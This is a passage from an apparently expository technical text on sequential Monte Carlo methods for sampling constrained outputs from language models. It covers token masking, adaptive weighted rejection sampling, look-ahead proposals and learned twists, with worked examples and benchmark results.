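The programming library from Lew and colleagues, called LLaMPPL, lets a user describe such tasks without writing the SMC algorithm. The user writes a short Python function for one step, and the library runs it for every particle and keeps track of the weights. Three commands do most of the work:

- `sample` draws a value, such as the next token, from a distribution. If the user supplies a separate proposal, the library draws from that and multiplies the weight by the ratio of the two probabilities.
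- `condition` requires a statement to be true, and sets the weight to zero if it is false.
- `observe` multiplies the weight by the probability of a given value under a given distribution.

For example, a step that limits word length samples a token and then applies `condition` to the words so far. Prompt intersection is the task of finding text that is likely after each of two prompts. Each step samples a token using the first prompt and applies `observe` to the same token using the second. Chan and colleagues tried this task on GPT-2 with the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and "Carl Sagan" was among the completions with a high combined probability.

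### The shared cache of prefixes

Particles often share long prefixes because they all start from the same prompt and resampling copies them. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, Lew and colleagues store all the prefixes in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch until they diverge. Each node holds the key and value vectors the network computed for one token and the probabilities for the next token.

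When a particle needs next-token probabilities, the program looks up the particle's text in the tree. If another particle has already requested the same prefix, the probabilities are stored there. Otherwise the network processes only the new tokens, because the stored vectors for earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. Copying a particle therefore requires no new network computation, and K clones of one prefix can draw their next tokens from a single set of probabilities.

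Extra particles still use memory. In one of McCurdy and colleagues' test runs with Llama 3.1 8B, peak GPU memory was 15.8 GiB with one particle and 26.2 GiB with eight.

### An example with ten checks

Suppose an output has ten segments, and each passes a check with probability 1/2 whatever came before. The acceptance rate is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Rejection sampling needs 1,024 drafts on average, or 10,240 segments if it finishes every draft. If it stops each draft at the first failure, the average draft has about two segments, and the total is about 2,046.

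With 20 particles, the model as the proposal and resampling after every check, SMC generates 20 × 10 = 200 segments. About half the particles fail each check, and copies of the survivors replace them. The run fails only if all 20 particles fail the same check. The chance of this is about one in a million per check and one in 100,000 over the whole run. With ten particles, SMC would generate only 100 segments, but the run would fail about 1% of the time.

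The gap widens quickly with length because every additional check doubles the expected number of drafts in rejection sampling but adds only 20 segments to a 20-particle SMC run. With 20 segments, rejection sampling needs about a million drafts on average, or 2.1 million segments with early stopping. SMC needs 400 segments and fails about once in 50,000 runs.

The estimate of Z also improves. With ten segments and 20 particles, the standard deviation of Ẑ is about 0.8 times Z. The alternative estimate, the fraction of 20 complete drafts that pass, has a standard deviation of about seven times Z and is usually zero.

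In this example, the output of a successful run is an exact draw from the target, because a segment's chance of passing does not depend on the text before it. But the 20 final particles are far from independent. Any given pair has about a 67% chance of descending from the same first segment, so a user who wants 20 varied outputs should run SMC several times.

Golowich and colleagues propose a variant that cannot run out of particles in this example. It repeatedly picks a random survivor, extends it and keeps the result if it passes the check, until it has 20 new particles. It generates 40 segments per check on average, or 400 in total.

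### The same acceptance rate with only a final test

If a single test of the finished output replaces the ten checks, and one output in 1,024 passes it, SMC gives every prefix the same weight until the end. Its 20 particles are then effectively 20 independent drafts, and all 20 fail in 98% of runs. Repeating the run until one succeeds takes about 1,034 complete outputs on average, slightly more than the 1,024 for rejection sampling, because each run finishes all 20 drafts even if an early one passes.

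The acceptance rate is the same in both examples, so we can't tell from it alone whether SMC will save work. Real constraints often fall between these extremes, with some violations visible early and others only at the end.

| | Rejection sampling | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Each accepted output is an exact draw from the target | Generally approximate, approaching the target as N grows |
| Cost | 1/Z drafts on average for a pass-or-fail property | About N outputs per run, though a small Z may require a large N |
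| Independence of samples | Accepted outputs are independent | Particles from one run can share a beginning, while separate runs are independent |
| Information needed | A test of complete outputs | The same test, plus a useful score for prefixes if it is to save work |
| Visibility of failure | Returns nothing if no draft passes | Returns nothing if all weights reach zero, but can also return valid text from a distribution far from the target |

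## Choosing how each next token is proposed

With unlimited particles, SMC would reach the target distribution from any proposal that can produce every valid output, but with only ten or twenty, the choice of proposal largely determines how close it gets. The simplest proposal is the unmodified model. Token masking checks only the next token, while other proposals also account for whether the prefix can still be completed, or how likely that is.

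### How token masking works

Before each draw, a masking program checks every token in the vocabulary. It sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This total, the unmasked mass m(s) after prefix s, is the probability that the model's own next token would pass the check. Each permissible token v then has probability p(v | s) / m(s) of being drawn.

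Many deployed systems use masking on its own, without weights or resampling. *The Parser Already Knows* lists the masking tools XGrammar and Outlines as components of SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users. Dang and colleagues say that OpenAI's API also uses constrained decoding.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masked text always satisfies the grammar if generation ends, but generation may not end within the token limit. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens one JSON bracket after another. The mask allows each bracket because some longer text could close them all, but the program reaches its limit with the brackets still open.

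### How masking distorts the distribution

In the two-token example, A and B are both permissible first tokens, so masking draws A 90% of the time, as the model does. It then forbids y, leaving x as the only second token, so it returns Ax 90% of the time, whereas the target probability of Ax is 9.1%. Keeping the first token of a failed draft and redrawing the second gives the same distribution. Every output is valid, but the KL divergence from the target to the sampler falls only from 2.31 nats for the unconstrained model to 1.80 nats.

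*The Parser Already Knows* shows the same effect with 17 equally likely strings: 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. The model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, so half of the masked outputs start with 0. The mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears half the time instead of once in 17.

A short calculation shows which outputs masking produces too often. Masking divides the model's probability by the unmasked mass at every step, so it generates a valid output x with probability p(x) / M(x), where M(x) is the product of the unmasked masses along the way. The target probability is p(x) / Z. Lipkin and colleagues take the ratio of the two:

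target(x) / masked(x) = M(x) / Z

Masking over-represents x if M(x) is below Z and under-represents it if M(x) is above Z. The ratio M(x)/Z is 0.01/0.099, or about 0.1, for Ax and 0.9/0.099, or about 9.1, for Bx.

Masking is exact when M(x) is the same for every valid output. In the previous section's example, each of ten segments had a one-half chance of passing its check, whatever came before. If each segment were a single token, M(x) would be 1/1,024 for every valid output, and a single masked output would be an exact draw from the target. A constraint can therefore be very hard to satisfy without causing distortion. Distortion occurs when the mask later removes more probability after some prefixes than after others.

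Lew and colleagues asked for continuations of "The Fed says" in which no word has more than five letters. One masked output was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg...". Others broke off at "infl" and "meet". The mask permits "mortg" because it has exactly five letters, but the natural next token would make "mortgage", which is too long. The program is then left with a prefix that has no good continuation. SMC produced "it will buy $100B in debt per month" and went on for two more fluent sentences.

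The size of the distortion varies widely between constraints. *The Parser Already Knows* measured it for Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for short bit-vector formulas. The KL divergence from the target to masking ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, with an average of 0.16. On four Spider database queries, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.418. These figures probably understate the distortion, because the calculation covers only valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples and rescales both distributions to add up to 1 over that set. Any probability that masking puts on strange outputs outside the set is not counted.

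### Correcting the distortion with weights

The weight factor from the previous section is the product of two ratios, p(xₜ | s) / q(xₜ | s) and ψ(sxₜ) / ψ(s), where s is the prefix before token xₜ. Under masking, q(xₜ | s) is p(xₜ | s) / m(s), where m(s) is the probability mass that the mask leaves in place, so the first ratio equals m(s). If ψ is the pass-or-fail checker behind the mask, both scores in the second ratio are 1, and the weight factor is m(s). The program already computes m(s) to normalize q, so the factor requires no extra computation.

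In the two-token example, the first factor is 1 for every particle. The second is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking produces Ax with probability 0.9 and weight 0.01, and Bx with probability 0.1 and weight 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.009 and 0.090, which are the model's own probabilities for the two valid outputs and sum to Z.

Lew and colleagues describe this weight as a form of hindsight. The factor for drawing "mortg" depends on how much the mask removed before that token, which may have been very little. The weight drops one step later, when the mask removes nearly everything the model would have written next. Resampling can then replace the particle with a copy of a better one. The factor does not depend on which permitted token is drawn next, so a program could resample before drawing it.

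However, the weights can only affect the result when the particles differ. With one particle, the program returns Bx 10% of the time, the same as without weights. With ten particles, it returns Bx 60.6% of the time, and this rate approaches the correct 90.9% as the number of particles grows. Nearly all of the error with ten particles comes from runs in which no particle starts with B, which happens 34.9% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Such a run can only return Ax, yet its output is valid and its ten weights are equal, so its effective sample size is 10, the maximum. In the remaining runs, the program returns Bx 93% of the time.

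The unmodified model is about as unlikely to produce an output that starts with B, but it fails differently. The table gives the results for ten particles. The last row is for an ideal proposal that uses Φ*, the chance that each prefix will lead to a valid output.

| Proposal, ten particles | Returns Ax | Returns Bx | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5.9% | 58.9% | 35.3% |
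| Token masking with weights | 39.4% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Exact look-ahead | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |

In this example, any output the unmodified model returns is an exact draw from the target. With masking, the runs that would have returned nothing mostly return Ax instead. An application that needs some valid output every time may prefer masking. Someone who needs the right distribution is better off with the unmodified model, whose failures are visible, and could use rejection sampling here, which takes 10.1 drafts on average.

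On longer outputs with many checks, masking usually makes better use of the particles. Suppose the unmasked mass at some step is 0.2. With the unmodified model, a particle's factor at this step is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Out of 20 particles, about 16 fail, and resampling replaces them with copies of the other four. With masking, all 20 particles survive with a factor of 0.2 and remain distinct. The average factor is the same in both cases. Lew and colleagues recommend choosing proposals that reduce the variance of the weight factor, and masking reduces it to zero for a given prefix. The factor still varies between prefixes, such as 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

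Exact look-ahead, which draws each token with the target's own next-token probabilities, would remove that variation as well. If the program also used Φ* as the twist, every particle would have weight Z after every token. A single particle would be an exact draw from the target, but Φ* is generally too hard to compute.

### Avoiding a check of the whole vocabulary

Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. For grammars and regular expressions, specialised software can work out the mask in advance or check many tokens together. Lipkin and colleagues mention times as low as ten microseconds for XGrammar. But some useful checkers are ordinary programs that test one prefix at a time. In one of Lipkin and colleagues' tasks, a model describes the goal of an agent that stacks blocks, and the checker simulates the agent's plan. Each check takes 11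 milliseconds, so masking a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take more than 18 minutes for each token generated.

Lipkin and colleagues avoid this by using rejection sampling for each token. The program draws a token from the model's next-token distribution and checks it. If the token fails, the program removes it from the distribution, rescales the rest and draws again. Removing forbidden tokens leaves the ratios between the allowed ones unchanged, so the accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking. Each failed draw uses one call to the checker but no new network computation, because the program already has the probabilities of all the other tokens.

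This gives the program a token but not the weight m(s), since it has not checked the whole vocabulary. The number of failures contains some information about m(s). Dividing one by the number of draws gives a biased estimate, though, as it did for complete outputs. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) obtains an unbiased estimate by continuing to a second acceptance:

1. Draw tokens from the model, removing each one that fails, until a token passes. This is the particle's next token. Let ψ₀ be the total probability that the model originally gave to the tokens rejected so far. (This symbol comes from Lipkin and colleagues and has nothing to do with the twist ψ.)
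2. Continue drawing in the same way, without putting the rejected tokens back, until a token passes again. It may be the same token as before. Its only use is to end the count.
3. Let n be the number of rejections in both steps together. Multiply the particle's weight by (1 − ψ₀) / (n + 1).

If the program put rejected tokens back, the formula would be 1 / (n + 1), the correction for a count that ends at the second success (see the section on rejection sampling). The factor 1 − ψ₀ adjusts for the tokens the program removed.

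In the two-token example, the true unmasked mass after A is 0.01. AWRS has three possible courses there:

| Draws after A | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| y fails, x passes, x passes | 0.99 | (1 − 0.99) / 2 = 0.005 |
| x passes, y fails, x passes | 0.0099 | 1/2 |
| x passes, x passes | 0.0001 | 1 |

None of the three estimates is correct, but their average is 0.00495 + 0.00495 + 0.0001 = 0.01.

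### Why an unbiased estimate is enough

A particle's weight is now a product of estimates, one for each token. Each estimate is correct on average for its prefix, and the random errors at different steps are independent, so for any output x the expected product is M(x), as with exact masking. The expected weight on x is still p(x)Φ(x), so the estimate of Z stays unbiased, and the output distribution still approaches the target as the number of particles grows. However, because the weights are noisier, a program may need more particles to reach the same accuracy.

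If the estimates were biased, their errors would multiply with each token. If each estimate were 5% too high on average, the expected weight of a 50-token output would be about 11 times too large, and that of a 100-token output about 131 times. The program would then favour long outputs, however many particles it used.

AWRS uses rejection sampling inside SMC. It chooses each token by rejection, and a rejected token wastes little computation. The weights and resampling account for whether the prefix was a good one to continue, which cannot be determined by checking one token at a time.

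### How many tokens AWRS has to check

A forbidden token costs time only if it comes up before a permissible one. In the first round, a forbidden token v does so with probability π(v) = p(v) / (p(v) + m), where m is the unmasked mass. Lipkin and colleagues show that the expected number of checks over both rounds is

2 + the sum of 2π(v) − π(v)² over all forbidden tokens v

Suppose m is 0.01. If a single forbidden token has the remaining 0.99 of the probability, AWRS needs about three checks, while rejection sampling that puts failed tokens back would need 200 for two acceptances. But if 99,000 forbidden tokens share the 0.99 equally, AWRS also needs about 200, because removing one of them barely raises the chance that the next draw is allowed. AWRS has an advantage when a few forbidden tokens hold much of the probability.

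Those cases seem to be typical. In a benchmark of difficult text patterns, AWRS typically checked only two or three tokens per step. Rejecting single tokens took 0.16 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 for full masking, with equal accuracy. The second round usually added a single check, ending at its first draw in 72% of cases with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 85% with 8 billion and 92% with 70 billion. Larger models put less probability on forbidden tokens, so AWRS runs fewer checks for them.

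The worst case is still slow, and in SMC all the other particles may have to wait for the slowest one. Lipkin and colleagues therefore describe versions that stop early. In one, the user sets a limit on the rejected probability. When the first round exceeds this limit, the program draws one more token and keeps it whether it passes or fails. If the token fails, the particle's weight becomes zero and resampling can replace the particle. If it passes, a modified formula keeps the estimate unbiased. Tokens from this version no longer follow the masked distribution exactly, but the weights account for the difference.

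Many users also restrict a model to its most probable tokens, for example those that make up the top 90% of probability (top-p sampling). A program can apply this restriction first and run AWRS on the remaining tokens, in which case the restricted model replaces p in the target. It can instead treat the restriction as part of the constraint, so that the weights also correct for the probability the restriction removes at each step. Either way, the user must make sure the restriction leaves at least one permissible token.

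### How strict the checker is

The best pass-or-fail checker accepts a prefix only if at least one valid output starts with it. Such a checker is feasible for the text patterns, but not for a requirement such as passing software tests. For Python code, Lipkin and colleagues suggest checking that the syntax is correct so far, that no variables are undefined, and that the code runs without error up to the last complete statement. These checks reject many bad programs early without predicting the test results.

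A looser checker allows more tokens that lead to invalid outputs, so the weights have to correct for them. A particle can reach a point where no token is permissible, or finish with an output that fails the final test, and in either case its weight becomes zero. The target distribution stays the same, but the program may need more particles.

### Masking that respects the length limit

Ordinary masking permits a token if some valid output of any length could follow it. Dang and colleagues forbid every token that has no valid completion within the remaining token budget, and call this globally constrained decoding. The abbreviation GCD is ambiguous. *The Parser Already Knows* uses it for grammar-constrained decoding, which means ordinary token masking, and it can also stand for "greedy constrained decoding".

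The method works for constraints that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states. It starts in one, updates its state as it reads each token, and accepts the text if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. For a JSON object that contains one integer, the automaton might use separate states for positions after the opening bracket, inside the field name, inside the number and after the closing bracket.

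Before generation starts, the program works backwards from the accepting states. It records which states can reach an accepting state in one more token, then in two, and so on up to the budget. During generation, it finds the state each candidate token would lead to and looks up whether that state can still reach an accepting state within the remaining budget. If the model is in the middle of the integer and has room for only a closing bracket and the end marker, ordinary masking would still permit another digit, but globally constrained decoding permits only the bracket. The program runs these steps as matrix operations on the GPU, for the whole vocabulary at once.

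Forcing the text to end in this way could produce unnatural outputs, such as a number that stops too soon, but the weights also correct for this. If the model gave the closing bracket little probability, the unmasked tokens have little total probability at that step, so the particle gets a low weight and is unlikely to survive resampling.

This kind of look-ahead checks only whether a valid completion exists. In the two-token example, both A and B have a valid completion within two tokens, so globally constrained decoding without weights still returns Ax 90% of the time.

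### Estimating how likely a completion is

To estimate how likely a valid completion is, Dang and colleagues add a hidden Markov model. This much simpler model of text moves at random between hidden states and draws each token from a distribution that depends only on the current state. They train it on samples from the language model to roughly imitate it. Because the simpler model's future depends only on its current hidden state, a program can sum the probabilities of all valid continuations by dynamic programming, working backwards through the combinations of hidden states and automaton transitions. This sum is infeasible to compute for the language model itself. Other methods train a small network or classifier to predict the probability of a valid completion.

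The resulting proposal combines the two models:

q(v | s) is proportional to p(v | s)ʷ × h(v | s, constraint)¹⁻ʷ

Here h is the hidden Markov model's next-token probability, given that its complete output will satisfy the constraint, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the user tunes. If the hidden Markov model perfectly matched the language model in the two-token example, it would give A a probability of 1/11. With w at 0.5, the proposal would draw A 49% of the time and B 51%, and ten weighted particles would return Bx 89% of the time, compared with 60.6% for masking. In practice, the hidden Markov model only roughly approximates the language model, which is a reason to keep the language model in the formula.

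The automaton's size can be a problem. In a deterministic automaton, each token leads from a given state to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton allows several next states and can be much smaller. For the SQL grammar, the token-level nondeterministic automaton had 31,858 states, while building the deterministic version ran out of memory. But a nondeterministic automaton may accept the same text by several paths, and the calculation counts the text once for each path. The proposal therefore favours such texts, but the importance weights correct for this.

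### Results for the look-ahead proposals

Dang and colleagues compared the proposals within SMC on 1,000 function-calling requests, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a limit of 128 tokens. With four particles, ordinary masking satisfied the JSON constraint 95.3% of the time, and both look-ahead proposals did so 100% of the time. Ordinary masking reached only 95.4% with 16 particles, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in requests where nearly every particle hit the token limit before finishing. When the same function calls had to follow a Python-like format, masking satisfied the constraint 98.1% of the time with four particles and 99.2% with 16, while both look-ahead proposals again did so 100% of the time.

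They also measured accuracy as a percentage. A function call was correct if it named the right function with the right arguments. For Spider, they used 500 questions and counted a query as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query.

| Task and proposal | 1 particle | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON function calls, token masking | 66.4 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
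| JSON function calls, hidden Markov model with 1,024 states | 65.4 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| JSON function calls, hidden Markov model with 16,384 states | 66.5 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Spider, token masking | 59.8 | – | 65.4 | 67.2 | – |
| Spider, globally constrained decoding | 59.0 | – | 66.8 | 69.0 | – |
| Spider, hidden Markov model with 1,024 states | 56.2 | – | 67.9 | 69.1 | – |

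With a single particle, the weights have no effect and the program returns whatever the proposal generates. In that case, the smaller hidden Markov model lowers accuracy, by 3.6 points on Spider. With four or more particles, the look-ahead proposals are more accurate on both tasks, but only by about one to two and a half points. The standard error is about two points for an accuracy near 68% on 500 questions. Using the same questions for every method makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the Spider differences alone would still be weak evidence. The function-calling results, from twice as many examples, also favor the look-ahead proposals, partly because almost 5% of the JSON outputs produced with masking were invalid.

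The running times differ far more than the accuracies. On an H100 GPU, unconstrained generation took 1.69 milliseconds per token. Ordinary masking took 1.08 times as long, and globally constrained decoding took 1.10 times as long. Decoding with a hidden Markov model took 3.1 times as long with 1,024 states, 4.9 times with 4,096 and 10.2 times with 16,384. The hidden Markov model also requires a one-off preparation of about two GPU-hours to generate two million training samples and between 0.2 and 3 GPU-hours to train the model.

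When a constraint can be expressed as a finite automaton, globally constrained decoding therefore looks like an easy improvement on ordinary masking. It removes the failures at the length limit and adds about 2% to the time per token. With eight particles on Spider, it scored within 0.1 points of the version with the hidden Markov model. The large hidden Markov model is harder to justify, because on function calls with 16 particles it was only 0.1 points more accurate than the small one and took more than three times as long per token.

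A hidden Markov model can also supply the twist, so that its estimate of how likely a valid completion is affects which particles survive as well as which tokens they draw. Dang and colleagues tested this with GPT2-Large on a task that requires each sentence to include three to five given words. Ordinary masking gives little guidance there, because almost any token is allowed while there is still room to include the missing words. Using the hidden Markov model for both the proposal and the twist produced sentences closer to human-written references than masking did with the same number of particles, and closer than using it for the proposal alone.

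## Scoring partial text by its chance of satisfying the property

The proposal determines which tokens the particles draw, and the twist determines which particles survive resampling. A pass-or-fail checker is a crude twist. In the two-token example, it scores A and B equally, although B leads to a valid output 90 times as often. A better twist estimates how likely each prefix is to lead to a valid output. Programmers can write such a twist by hand or train a neural network to compute it.

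### The optimal twist

The optimal twist is Φ*, the average potential of a prefix's completions. Every continuation of a prefix s starts with some next token v, so the average splits into one part per token:

Φ*(s) = the sum of p(v | s) × Φ*(sv) over all next tokens v

On complete outputs Φ* equals Φ, and on the empty prefix it equals Z.

Any twist ψ also defines a proposal, which draws v with probability proportional to p(v | s) × ψ(sv). Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given twist, this twisted proposal minimises the variance of the next weight factor. The factor becomes

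gₜ = (the sum of p(v | s) × ψ(sv) over all v) / ψ(s)

The weight factor does not depend on which token the particle draws. When ψ is a pass-or-fail checker, the twisted proposal is token masking, and the factor is m(s), the total probability the model gives to the unmasked tokens.

If ψ is Φ*, the recursion makes the sum equal to Φ*(s), and the twisted proposal is the exact look-ahead from the previous section. When we multiply the proposal's token probabilities along an output x, the intermediate values of Φ* cancel and leave p(x)Φ(x)/Z, so every particle is an exact draw from the target.

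For outputs of a fixed length, only the ratios between scores at the same step matter. Doubling every score at one step doubles every particle's weight, and the next step divides that factor out. A twist can therefore be perfect even if its values are far from those of Φ*, as long as the ratios at each step are the same.

### Errors in the twist and errors in the potential

The table shows how a wrong twist affects the two-token example. Each row uses the twisted proposal, and the target probability of Bx is 90.9%.

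| Scores for A and B | Chance of drawing B first | Returns Bx with ten particles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.9 (exact) | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.05 and 0.5 (rough estimate) | 52.6% | 89.3% |
| 1 and 1 (pass-or-fail checker) | 10% | 60.6% |
| 0.9 and 0.01 (reversed) | 0.12% | 1.2% |

The weights are equal after the first token in every row, so a program that resamples only when they become uneven would not resample at that point. The rough estimate gives a ratio of 10 between B and A instead of the correct 90, yet ten particles nearly make up for the error. The reversed twist draws B about once in 811 attempts and then gives it 8,100 times the weight of an A. All four rows approach 90.9% as the number of particles grows, but the last one gets close only with thousands of particles. A wrong twist doesn't change the target, but it raises the variance of the weights, so an accurate result requires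 more particles.

By contrast, an error in the final potential changes the target distribution. Suppose Φ comes from a classifier that gives Ax a score of 1 and Bx only 0.1, although both are equally good. Then p × Φ is 0.009 for each, and the target gives each a probability of one half. Rejection sampling and SMC both sample from this wrong target, and extra drafts or particles only bring the results closer to it. A more accurate final potential therefore improves the results of both methods, while a better twist helps only SMC.

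Twist errors are harmless in the limit, with two exceptions. SMC never recovers a prefix that the twist has scored zero, and the correction works only if the program uses the weights. A program that simply returns a single draw from the twisted proposal follows the distribution in the middle column of the table.

In *LatticeSMC*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) prove the same result for models that generate dance and music in chunks. They also add an exponent between 0 and 1 that weakens a score the user does not fully trust. At 0, the score has no effect until the end. In one experiment, a learned twist did worse than using no twist. With 32 particles and a reward for repeated movements, SMC with the learned twist averaged 0.871, while generating 32 complete sequences and drawing one by weight averaged 0.895. SMC with the reward earned so far as its score averaged 0.924.

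### Scores written by hand

Many useful twists are short programs. For database queries, Loula and colleagues check whether the columns in a partial query belong to the tables it uses. A grammar alone would accept "SELECT salary FROM departments" even if only the employees table has a salary column. The checker must not score this query zero straight after "departments", because the model might go on to write "JOIN employees", and a zero would rule out that valid query. It can safely give a low positive score there, and a zero once the list of tables has ended if none of them has the column.

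When a partial program runs on a test case and a complete top-level statement crashes, the score can be zero, because no later line can repair the crash. If a variable has the wrong value, the score should fall but stay above zero, because a later line might still correct it.

The twisted proposal needs a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of computation when each score requires running a program. One solution is to draw tokens from the model, with or without a mask, and use the score only in the weights. Loula and colleagues also describe ways to approximate the proposal and the weight together without changing the intermediate targets.

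McCurdy and colleagues used the simpler proposal, the unmodified model, in their work on English grammar practice. With one particle, the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen 2 used the required construction in 58% of its replies. With eight particles it did so in 98%, above the 96% that an earlier study reported for a model 140 times larger. When they also restricted the vocabulary to words that advanced beginners know, the rate with eight particles was still 94%.

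These figures do not show how much the prefix score contributed. If every prompt had an acceptance rate of 58%, at least one of eight complete drafts would succeed 99.9% of the time, even without a prefix score. Hand-written twists matter more when the acceptance rate is low.

### A syntactic tagger as the twist

In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) built a twist for a much rarer property. The user supplies a sentence's grammatical tree without the words, and the model must fill them in. For a tree that calls for "there", a verb, an adverb, an article and a noun, one result was "There is always a chance".

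The potential is computed with a tetratagger, a parser that treats parsing as labelling. Each word gets two tags, which describe where the word and its parent phrase sit in the tree, except the last word, which gets one. A sentence of L words therefore has 2L − 1 tags, which together determine the tree. The potential is the probability that the parser assigns to the requested tags given the whole sentence.

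For the twist, Xefteri and colleagues trained a second tetratagger that reads only from left to right. It consists of two small linear layers on top of the language model's internal representation of the text. The score of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of the requested tags so far, two per word. When the sentence is complete, the program replaces this product with the potential from the full parser.

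This twist ignores the tags still to come. That does no harm if the remaining words are about equally hard to place after every prefix, because a factor common to all prefixes cancels. The left-to-right tagger is much less accurate than the full parser. Its F1 score, which measures how well the phrases in two trees agree and is 100 for a perfect match, was 69 with GPT2-large and 72 with Llama3-8B, compared with 95 for the full parser. As a twist, the tagger only has to rank prefixes well enough to guide resampling.

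| F1 between requested and generated trees | GPT2-large | Llama3-8B-Instruct, no examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from the model | 12.3 | 29.4 |
| SMC, model as proposal, 20 particles | 28.3 | 58.2 |
| SMC, proposal that uses parts of speech, 6 particles | about 93 | about 93 |

GPT-4 scored 47 on the same task when prompted with the tree, and 53 with five examples. The twist roughly doubled the small models' scores, but the proposal improved them most. The proposal multiplies the model's probability for a word by the probability from a simple word model that uses the part of speech required at this position and the next. With this proposal, GPT2-large scored 83 at the smallest number of particles tested, and using more than six particles added little.

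With the plain model as proposal and five examples in the prompt, SMC did slightly worse than importance sampling, which ignores the twist. GPT2-large became repetitive with the better proposal, because the word model restricted its vocabulary.

### Which properties show early

A twist can help only if Φ* differs between the particles' prefixes. If every prefix has the same chance of success until the last token, as in the earlier example where one output in 1,024 passes a single final test, SMC can't use even the exact Φ* to choose between prefixes. Predicting whether a text will end in the word "love" 50 tokens before the end is nearly as hard as predicting success in that example.

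Other properties become clear gradually. A book review that begins "I loved this book" will probably be positive, but in an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, one branch continues "but I don't recommend it". Broken grammar, overlong words and crashes in finished statements show up immediately. A wrong step in a calculation also immediately lowers the chance of a correct answer, but noticing it takes some understanding of the calculation. Process reward models are meant to detect such steps.

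When no rule can tell the prefixes apart, as with A and B in the two-token example, one could estimate Φ* by generating many continuations of each prefix and counting how many pass. This is practical for common properties. But if Φ* is 0.001, getting the standard error down to 30% of Φ* takes about 11,000 continuations, and SMC would need a separate estimate for every particle at every step.

A few such estimates are still worth making before choosing a method. A user can take a dozen half-finished outputs, generate continuations from each and compare the pass rates. If the rates hardly differ, no twist will help at that point in the text. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar check. In their experiments, looking ahead helped more when the future reward was easier to predict from the partial sequences.

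### Learning a twist from examples

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues introduced learned twists for language models to handle properties that no short program can judge early. They trained a neural network to score prefixes when the only signal is a potential on the finished text. Statisticians already used twists, but the SMC steering of Lew and colleagues had looked at most a few tokens ahead.

Their method, contrastive twist learning, compares two distributions over prefixes at each length t. One contains the first t tokens of outputs from the target. The other is the intermediate target that the current twist defines. Training minimises the KL divergence from the first to the second, summed over all lengths. The gradient has two parts:

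- Positive samples are prefixes of outputs from the target. Training raises their scores.
- Negative samples are prefixes from the current intermediate target. Training lowers their scores.

In the two-token example, suppose both first tokens start with a score of 1. Among the positive samples, 91% start with B, but only 10% of the negative ones do, so training raises B's score and lowers A's. This makes B more common among the negative samples, and the two effects balance when B's score is 90 times A's, which is the correct ratio of 0.9 to 0.01.

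Positive samples are hard to get because they must come from the target distribution, which the twist is meant to help sample from. If the property is common enough, rejection sampling produces exact samples. Otherwise, the program runs SMC or importance sampling with the current twist and weights the finished outputs by the true potential. Each finished output provides a training prefix of every length. Negative samples can come from the same runs, but their weights use the current twist instead of the potential.

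Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalises a twist that gives low scores to prefixes of good outputs. Such a twist would make SMC drop those prefixes early.

The twisted proposal also requires scores for all possible next tokens. Zhao and colleagues design the network to produce them all at once, as a language model does with its next-token probabilities. But at the last token, computing the true potential may require running a separate classifier on every candidate. The program therefore draws the last token using an approximate score, then multiplies the weight by the true potential divided by that score.

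### Twists as value functions

In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts the future reward from a given state. If the potential is the reward and the prefix is the state, Φ* is the value function of a model that keeps generating text as usual.

A second connection applies when the potential is e^(βr), where r is a reward and β sets how strongly the target favours it. Define V(s) as log Φ*(s) divided by β. The recursion for Φ* then becomes

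V(s) = (1/β) × log( the sum of p(v | s) × e^(βV(sv)) over all v )

This is the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The soft value differs from the average reward. If a prefix leads to a reward of 10 one time in 100 and to 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.1, but with β = 1 its soft value is log(0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰), or about 5.4. A network that predicts average reward would therefore score this prefix far too low if used as a twist.

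The connection provides other ways to train a twist. Soft Q-learning penalises violations of the recursion. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the model's continuation will have the property. SIXO trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target outputs from prefixes of ordinary ones. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) measures how far a twist is from optimal by its Bellman error, the amount by which it violates the recursion.

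### Sampling very rare outputs

Zhao and colleagues tested learned twists on TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The goal was to generate stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of drafts to produce one such story.

They compared samplers by how tightly each could bound log Z from above and below with up to about 2,000 samples. Importance sampling from the unmodified model generally found no story that met the threshold. SMC with the same proposal and a learned twist eventually produced tight bounds, which implies that its outputs were close to the target distribution. With the twisted proposal, both SMC and importance sampling produced tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Resampling made no difference in that case because the proposal already contained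 the twist's information.

The twist learned this using only approximate positive samples, with no exact samples from the target. But the sample counts exclude training, so rejection sampling may still take less computation overall for one or two outputs. Training a twist is worthwhile when a user needs many outputs from the same target.

### How close the learned proposals come

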